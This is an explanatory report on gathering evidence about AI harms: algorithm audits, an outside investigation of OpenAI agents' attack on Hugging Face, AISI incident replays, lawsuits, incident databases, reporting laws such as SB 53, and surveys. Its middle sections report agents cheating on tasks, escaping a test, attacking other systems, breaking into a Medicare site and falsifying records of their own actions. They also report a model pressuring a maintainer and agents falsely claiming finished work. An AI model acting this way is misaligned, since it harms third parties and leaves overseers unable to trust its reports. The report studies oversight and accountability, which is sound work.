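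Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the process took nearly two years. Their first freedom-of-information request produced the source code, a list of the model's 315 inputs and the city's own evaluations. Over the following year they also obtained the model. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of it instead. The file behind the charts turned out to contain the individual records, without names or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the journalists decided to use the records and delete them after publication.

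They had the model on their own computers, so they could run paired tests on thousands of real profiles. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman. It was more than twice as likely to flag someone with poor Dutch as someone who spoke it well.

The files also revealed problems that no test of the outputs could have identified. Age affected the score more than anything else, and young people scored highest, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880. The code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people from particular groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

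However, Rotterdam withheld which people in the training data had broken the rules. The journalists could show that the model gave women higher risk scores, but not whether its high scores were wrong more often for women than for men.

Amsterdam went further. When Lighthouse Reports asked about the city's own welfare model in 2023, officials handed over the code and documents immediately. European data protection law prevented them from sharing records of individual outcomes, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model, which selected welfare applications for investigation:

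| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By most of these measures the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. An auditor who reports a single measure has therefore made a judgement about what fairness means. Amsterdam chose the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

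Amsterdam then gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared in its tests. But in a live pilot from June to August 2023, the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. Without these results, the city would have believed that it had fixed the problem. It abandoned the model that November.

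This arrangement protects applicants' privacy, but it requires trusting the city, which could have returned false totals. When the city repeated parts of its earlier analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own results. Lighthouse Reports found no sign of manipulation, and the numbers largely matched internal reports the city had never published.

Agencies often do not record the characteristic an auditor needs. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had no data on ethnicity when journalists began to suspect its fraud checks. From 2012 to 2023 it scored more than 350,000 students on the risk that they were falsely claiming to live away from their parents. It used only their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. According to Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024), the scandal came to light after reporters spoke to 32 lawyers who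 had represented accused students.

DUO then asked the national statistics office for figures on students' countries of birth and origin. The office returned only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) combined these totals with DUO's records for about 215,000 students. Their method sorted students into three groups without using ethnicity. In the group with the highest share of high-risk ratings, DUO had rated 50 percent of students high risk, and an estimated 41 percent had a non-European migration background. In the group with the lowest share, the figures were 3 percent and about 10 percent.

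DUO had checked only 3,179 students by hand to see whether their grant was justified, so Holstege and colleagues compared how often different groups came under suspicion instead of comparing error rates. The difference in suspicion was enough to support a claim of indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million for refunds. It later set aside another €80 million to pay affected students up to €2,000 each, as Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* reports.

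### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs.) OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. This request was separate from any duty to report the attack to a government.

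For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about \$400,000 worth of its models free of charge. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

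OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and the messages the agents sent each other. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report. For example, it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had over 100. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

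These terms were somewhat more open than those of an earlier review. When METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's safety tests of a model that anyone could download, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received test tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and looked for ways to cheat. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

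Inside access also changed the explanation for the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents' goal was to steal the answers to the test, but they had already worked out how to produce the answers. Wijk and colleagues learned from the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had, that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could disguise their cheating. Hugging Face had traced about 17,600 actions in its own systems, but those records could show only what the agents did there.

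### Who set the questions

Critics objected that OpenAI had decided what the investigators could examine. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack or its plans to prevent another.

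METR had described what a full investigation would need shortly before this one began. The Decoder's summary of that proposal makes it possible to compare the two:

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One model, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, but not the main one |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board |
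| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

For a regulator, the most important omission is probably an explanation of why OpenAI did not stop the attack. The public's main source on this is OpenAI's own report, published the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its report did not include the instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

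Wijk and colleagues state nearly all of these restrictions, so a careful reader will not mistake their report for a full investigation. They also disclose a conflict of interest that outsiders could only have guessed at. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them in. They write that this worry affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is admirable, but the conflict they describe is a good reason to give some investigators a right of access that does not depend on an invitation.

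The criticism applies less to the evidence that OpenAI did provide. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. It selected these with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

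To check whether this collection was complete, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not rule out deliberate deception, but that would have required OpenAI to alter both consistently. Auditors could use the same check whenever two sets of records describe the same events.

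The additional material also allowed the investigators to correct mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage of a joint project, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers. The published account would have been much less reliable if the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned.

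### AI as a reader of evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if they had averaged only one million, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken one person around 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore used AI agents to do most of the reading. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation.

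Wijk and colleagues report that these AI readers were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

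Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the investigators' warning that relying on AI readers could weaken their investigation. They did not catch an AI reader lying, but admit that they might not have noticed if one had. They argue that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, which is clearly true. But more time and more human readers would have allowed more checking, as would a second opinion from another company's model.

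Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, have since measured how well AI can do this kind of work. They gave several models transcripts that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. When the researchers accepted false alarms on 5 percent of the innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cases in which an agent had cheated on its task and about 80 percent of those in which an agent had hidden its abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not yet suitable where an auditor has to catch nearly every case.

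The OpenAI inquiry's finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack is very unlikely to be wrong, because a few misread transcripts would hardly change the total. The investigators found no subtle or large-scale falsification, but this is weaker evidence, because a single missed case could overturn the conclusion that there was none. They know that their search, which identified falsified records in 96 transcripts, missed those of the agent that had set up the message board.

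The percentages also depended on how the investigators worded their instructions to the AI readers. Under a strict definition, at least 20 percent of the agents had expressed an interest in falsifying their records. Earlier searches used a looser definition that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring, and the figure was around 50 percent. An audit that relies on AI readers should therefore publish the instructions it gave them.

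### Running the incident again

Transcripts can suggest why an agent acted as it did, but investigators can test an explanation only by changing the circumstances and running the model again. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, they could have given it only solvable tasks and measured how much less it cheated. Their conclusion that impossible tasks contributed to the attack therefore rests mostly on what the agents wrote.

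The UK's AISI was able to replay an incident from one of its own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted, which makes it a near miss.

The model may have attacked because it did not realise the target was a real person. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was real and had nothing to do with the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When AISI asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that the attack would be harmful. A simple misunderstanding therefore seems unlikely to explain the behaviour, although the model may not have believed what AISI told it.

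Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the apparent improvement may disappear in ordinary use. AISI was also investigating a test it had run itself. It would be useful for someone else to repeat the replay and vary the conditions AISI chose, such as giving the model internet access.

### Evidence from lawsuits

Courts can order a company to produce evidence it would prefer to keep private, but in one of the best-known chatbot lawsuits, the central evidence came from the user's family. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint quotes the conversations at length and alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended the exchange.

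OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint had quoted the conversations selectively. OpenAI gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, so the public can read only the excerpts that the two sides chose. But the court has much better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than the doctors had in the bromide case, because it can read the whole record.

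US courts can also require each side to hand over relevant evidence before a trial, in a process called discovery. In a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The conversations went to the publishers' side, which wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. Researchers could use a collection that large to study many kinds of harm, but the order did not give them or the public access.

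Lawsuits are also a poor sample of harms. A family needs to know that a chatbot was involved, find the conversations and persuade a lawyer that the case is worth bringing, so deaths and severe injuries are far more likely to reach court than milder harms. Many cases end before trial. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits from families who alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children. When a case settles, the internal documents the family's lawyers obtained usually remain confidential.

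## Incident databases and compulsory reports

Few AI harms reach a court, and when a case settles, the evidence can stay out of public view. Volunteers and international bodies therefore compile lists of incidents, mostly from the news, and some governments require companies to report certain incidents to them.

### From news stories to records

Work on the AI Incident Database began in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), writes that aviation became safer by archiving its failures, whereas AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Anyone can submit an article or other account of an AI harm to the database. Editors decide whether it qualifies, group accounts of the same event under one number and write a short description. *Incident 1604*, on the Hugging Face attack, qualifies its main claims with "reportedly" and "allegedly" because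 the editors work from public accounts.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, automates this work in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models search a large news index for articles about AI harms, group those on the same event, and write a summary and labels. The monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. This category is much broader than near misses and includes a US congressman's call for a treaty on self-improving AI and an economist's warning about bank runs.

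The AI Incident Database holds over 1,600 reports, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). In late September 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 17,930 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many. Part of the difference comes from how the OECD counts. Among 16 of its records from 26 and 27 September, seven described possible future harm, and five covered overlapping episodes involving OpenAI's agents, which a human editor might have merged. Automatic labelling also introduces errors. The monitor's record of an OpenAI agent breaking into an Australian Medicare website describes direct harm to individuals' privacy, but the Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

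Both lists grow when the press pays more attention to AI, even if AI systems make no more errors than before. The OECD's monitor includes a case from Bengaluru in which a traffic camera mistook a guitar bag on a rider's back for a passenger without a helmet, and the rider got a 500-rupee fine. The case is in the monitor because the press reported it. As newsrooms assign more reporters to AI, more errors of this size will enter the lists.

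The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This can happen when coverage of AI grows faster than coverage of incidents. Suppose newspapers run 10,000 stories about AI one year, including 500 about incidents, and 30,000 the next, including 900 about incidents. The count rises by 80 percent while the share falls from 5 to 3 percent. Neither number shows whether AI has become more dangerous to use, because both depend on what newspapers print and neither accounts for how much people use AI.

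### Complaints on Reddit

Many harms are too small or too private to make the news. Rowe and colleagues at Google looked for them on Reddit. They collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and a language model flagged about 575,000 of them as describing AI harms. The model then condensed the topics of the flagged posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list of AI risks.

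Some of the results were missing from the expert lists that the team reviewed. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over losing an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Posts about agents rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory, and others described agents that confidently reported finishing work they had not done. The surges were visible within days, sooner than a database that relies on press coverage could register them. But very few posts discussed weapons development or the concentration of power, so the method is better suited to everyday harms.

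Many of the 575,000 posts don't describe an actual incident. The researchers included posts about hypothetical harms if the writer expressed dread or distress, and 45 percent of the posts were labeled for user frustration, which often meant a routine complaint. When two researchers checked 50 flagged posts, 35 were about AI harms. They also checked 50 unflagged posts and found one that the model had missed.

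The team reports from this check that the model caught 35 of 36 relevant posts, or 97 percent. That figure applies only to the sample, where half the posts were flagged, compared with about a tenth of the full collection. If one in 50 of the collection's unflagged posts was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught about 400,000, or 80 percent of the total. This estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on a single missed post.

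The number of posts about harms grew throughout the 18 months, but the choice of forums may explain part of the rise. The researchers picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of such posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study, so they were less likely to include forums where complaints had peaked earlier.

### Estimating what both lists missed

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a later catch.

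Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 30 appear on both. List A therefore caught 30 of list B's 150 incidents, or 20 percent. If it also caught 20 percent of all incidents, there must be 1,000 in total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{30} = 1{,}000$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of incidents on each list, and $m$ is the number on both. Together the lists contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are on neither. Because the overlap is small, chance alone gives a 95 percent range of roughly 700 to 1,300 for the total number of incidents.

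The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when both lists draw on the press. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and newspapers cover 300 of them. If list A includes 200 of those 300 and list B independently includes 150, they will share about 100. The formula then gives $200 \times 150 / 100 = 300$, which is the number of incidents the newspapers covered and leaves out the other 700.

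Poor matching has the opposite effect. If 10 of the 30 shared incidents go unmatched, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Multiple records of the same episode, like those in the OECD's monitor, make such mistakes more likely.

A better estimate would compare a press-based list with one from another source, such as hospital records or mandatory company reports. In US aviation, many sources contribute to the same records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

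### Crashes that companies must report

The fullest working example of compulsory AI incident reporting is a crash-reporting order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The order requires the companies it names, which include carmakers, suppliers of driving software and operators of automated fleets, to report a crash if the automated system was running within 30 seconds of the impact.

Since the reporting rule was revised in June 2025, companies have had five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag goes off, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The rule covers both self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise. Companies must also report less serious crashes involving self-driving vehicles monthly if the damage exceeds \$1,000.

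NHTSA publishes the individual reports, many of which describe events that would never make the news. Its first release, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems and 130 involving self-driving vehicles over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 and Honda for 90. Honda had several times as many equipped cars on the road, but it relied largely on owners to tell it about crashes, while Tesla's cars transmitted crash data automatically. The order still does not require companies to report mileage, so readers cannot tell from the reports whose system is safer.

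A company can also leave the most important fact out of its report. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company later paid a \$1.5 million civil penalty and a \$500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA could catch the omission because video of the crash existed. A regulator that receives a two-sentence summary of an incident inside an AI laboratory would have much less evidence to check it against.

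US rules on medical devices, including those that use AI, require reports of some near misses as well as harm. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The Food and Drug Administration, which collects the reports, warns that they cannot be used to calculate how often problems occur, partly because nobody knows how often each device is used. Errors by diagnostic software may also go unreported because they are easy to miss. For example, a radiologist who trusts a program that fails to detect a tumour may never learn of the mistake.

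### Deadlines in Europe and California

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Because those rules define which systems count as high-risk, delaying them in effect delays reporting under Article 73.

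Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply, including deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the statute's text, published by Counsel Stack, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the office is required to review only those reported by developers.

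| Event | Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, in certain cases |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days, in certain cases |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

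All these deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the incident. This works for a power cut, but a company that sells biased hiring software may never discover the bias unless it runs a paired test or compares hiring rates. If companies have to report problems but don't have to look for them, they have an incentive not to look.

The public also cannot tell whether companies meet the European deadlines. In September 2026 reporters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-used German wiki that May. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission then confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had received it. It isn't clear that the code required a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories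 cleanly.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, yet California's emergency office decided that SB 53 did not require a report. The law recognises only four types of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; death or injury after a developer loses control of a model; and a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over \$1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody and did not cause damage on that scale.

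The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the deception is covered only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Outside investigators invited by OpenAI later found that some agents had falsified records of what they did, which makes deception much easier to establish. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and this one tested hacking. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion therefore fits the wording better than that of KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's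 AI Law*, which reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The condition about catastrophic risk remains the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The investigators published their findings later that month.

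Arnold and Llerena object that a company must judge how much an event reveals about catastrophic risk before reporting it, although officials need the report to make that judgement themselves. Even a compulsory report would have contained little, because SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the company to say how it detected the problem, how long detection took or whether there had been earlier warnings.

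The emergency office replied that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair concern, since officials could receive more trivial notices than they can handle. But a form this short takes little effort to complete, so California could require it for a much wider range of events and demand details only for the serious ones. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

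### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Where no law requires a report, the public depends on the company to disclose the incident. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the intrusion.

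Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct the timeline. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented it during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. He made it public on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

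SB 53 would probably not have applied, since the agent hurt nobody, but its limit of 15 days from discovery would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August. The European code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have required a report by 17 August. Only better monitoring, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the break-in.

OpenAI's disclosure was still useful, because Australian agencies had not detected the break-in and learned from OpenAI which flaw the agent had exploited. But officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Officials were also responsible for some of the delay. Any reporting law should name an office to receive urgent reports and ensure that someone reads them.

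Albanese also said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. That may be justified, but it gives other companies a reason to keep quiet when they find a break-in the victim has missed.

### Confidentiality, liability and public access

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicine, and identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make. The table compares the main AI schemes on these choices.

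| Design choice | AI Incident Database | US crash order | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability | Mainly accountability | Mainly learning by government |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone, to a nonprofit | Named companies, to NHTSA | AI providers, to authorities | Frontier developers or the public, to the state |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and security | Safety | Safety, rights and security | Safety and security |
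| Stage of the risk | Mostly actual harm | Actual crashes | Actual harm, plus security breaches | Actual harm, plus some deception |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory, with a voluntary code | Compulsory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Public or anonymous | Public | Known to authorities | Known to the state |
| What follows | Public entry | Publication, investigations and recalls | Possible investigation | Review and an anonymised yearly summary |

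Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. US aviation therefore has separate systems. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. NASA runs a confidential scheme that removes names from reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, though not for accidents or crimes. None of the AI schemes in the table offers comparable protection.

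Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from keeping good records. McGregor explains that a company's written account of an AI harm can become evidence against it. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. McGregor advises companies to let their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would keep the evidence inside the company and make it harder for injured people to prove what the company knew.

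A law could keep a company's incident report out of damages suits while still letting plaintiffs seek the evidence behind it. US law already does this for the official accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, a company could describe its mistakes frankly to a regulator, and a family suing over a death could still demand evidence such as chat logs.

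McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, since they already have systems for sharing information about software flaws and companies are less likely to resist. This is probably the easiest place to start. Reports of security incidents would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and Medicare, but not the man poisoned by bromide or the applicant rejected by biased software.

Californians will see very little of what companies report under SB 53. The law exempts the reports from public records requests and requires only an anonymised summary each year from 2027. If the state receives two or three reports in a year, a summary vague enough to hide the companies' identities will reveal almost nothing.

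NHTSA is more open, publishing the company, date and severity of each crash, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version and their written account of what happened. Tesla has often done so, so the public learns that a crash occurred but not why. Publishing the company, date, product and type of harm for each AI incident would expose few trade secrets. Researchers also need a list that does not depend on the press to estimate how many incidents the existing databases miss, and these records would provide one.

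## Surveys and population statistics

An incident report exists only if a victim, a company or a journalist decides to make one. Surveys can reach people who told nobody they were harmed. They also include people who were not harmed, so researchers can estimate the share of people harmed, which they cannot do from incident databases alone. National statistics cover everyone but seldom record whether AI played a part.

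### Asking teenagers about sexual images

*AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of these, 6.4 percent said somebody had ever shared sexual images of them without consent, by phone or over the internet. When this group was asked "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?", 26 percent said yes, which is about 1.7 percent of all respondents.

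That estimate rests on about 30 people, so the true share of victims who would say yes could be anywhere from 17 to 35 percent. Ten careless or joking answers would account for a third of the AI cases. The estimate also covers more than deepfakes, because the survey told respondents that AI use could mean making or altering images, changing a voice or using a chatbot. A victim could say yes if someone had shared a real photograph and written the accompanying messages with ChatGPT.

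Some victims cannot know whether AI was involved. The researchers counted "I don't know" as no AI, so they think their figures are too low. They seem to be right about fake nudes, since people usually know which photographs of themselves exist. Victims' uncertainty is a bigger problem for the survey's other main question, about adults who ask children online for sexual talk or images. Only 8.6 percent of those victims reported AI, but a child who believed a disguised voice would have had no reason to report it. Adults are unsure too. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports that 67 percent of 1,700 people surveyed in England and Wales said they had seen a deepfake or might have.

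The Australian survey also asked about the whole of childhood, and the median age when someone first shared a victim's images was 14. An 18-year-old respondent turned 14 in 2021 or 2022, before most of today's image generators existed. A lifetime figure mixes those years with recent ones and relies on memory, so it will be slow to show whether the problem is growing. A question about the past 12 months would track growth better but would need a much larger sample. In a national study in 2021, 7.6 percent said their images had been shared without consent, so there is no sign yet that AI has raised the total.

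Cubitt and colleagues recruited respondents from an online panel and matched the sample to the population by age, sex and location. They sent 39,196 invitations, and about 5 percent of those invited completed the survey. Weighting cannot correct the result if victims were more or less willing than others to answer.

The paper concludes that AI-enabled abuse disproportionately targeted boys, because 37.5 percent of the boys whose images had been shared reported that AI was used, compared with 19.7 percent of the girls. But more girls than boys had their images shared, so the gap is smaller as a share of all respondents, at about 1.9 percent of boys and 1.5 percent of girls. These percentages represent roughly 18 boys and 13 girls, too few to show who is at greater risk of having images shared with the help of AI.

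The survey's most useful finding may be that 35.4 percent of those who had experienced either kind of abuse had told no other person. Between 9 and 13 percent had told an authority, a category that included teachers and doctors as well as police and hotlines. (The range is given because it is unclear whether the published 13.2 percent refers to all victims or only to those who told someone.) Official records would therefore miss roughly nine in ten victims. Slightly more victims had told a chatbot than an authority, although the difference could be due to chance. Fewer than one in five of those who told a chatbot had also told a person, so chatbot companies' logs may contain accounts of abuse that no police force has.

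Small changes in a question can produce very different numbers. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports that 44 percent of 1,314 US teenagers surveyed had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI images. According to Common Sense Media, one in four of those who had seen such material said it showed them or someone they knew. That is about 11 percent of all the teenagers surveyed, more than six times the Australian figure, but it is not the share who were victims, because dozens of respondents may know the same victim.

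### How one company changed a hotline's total

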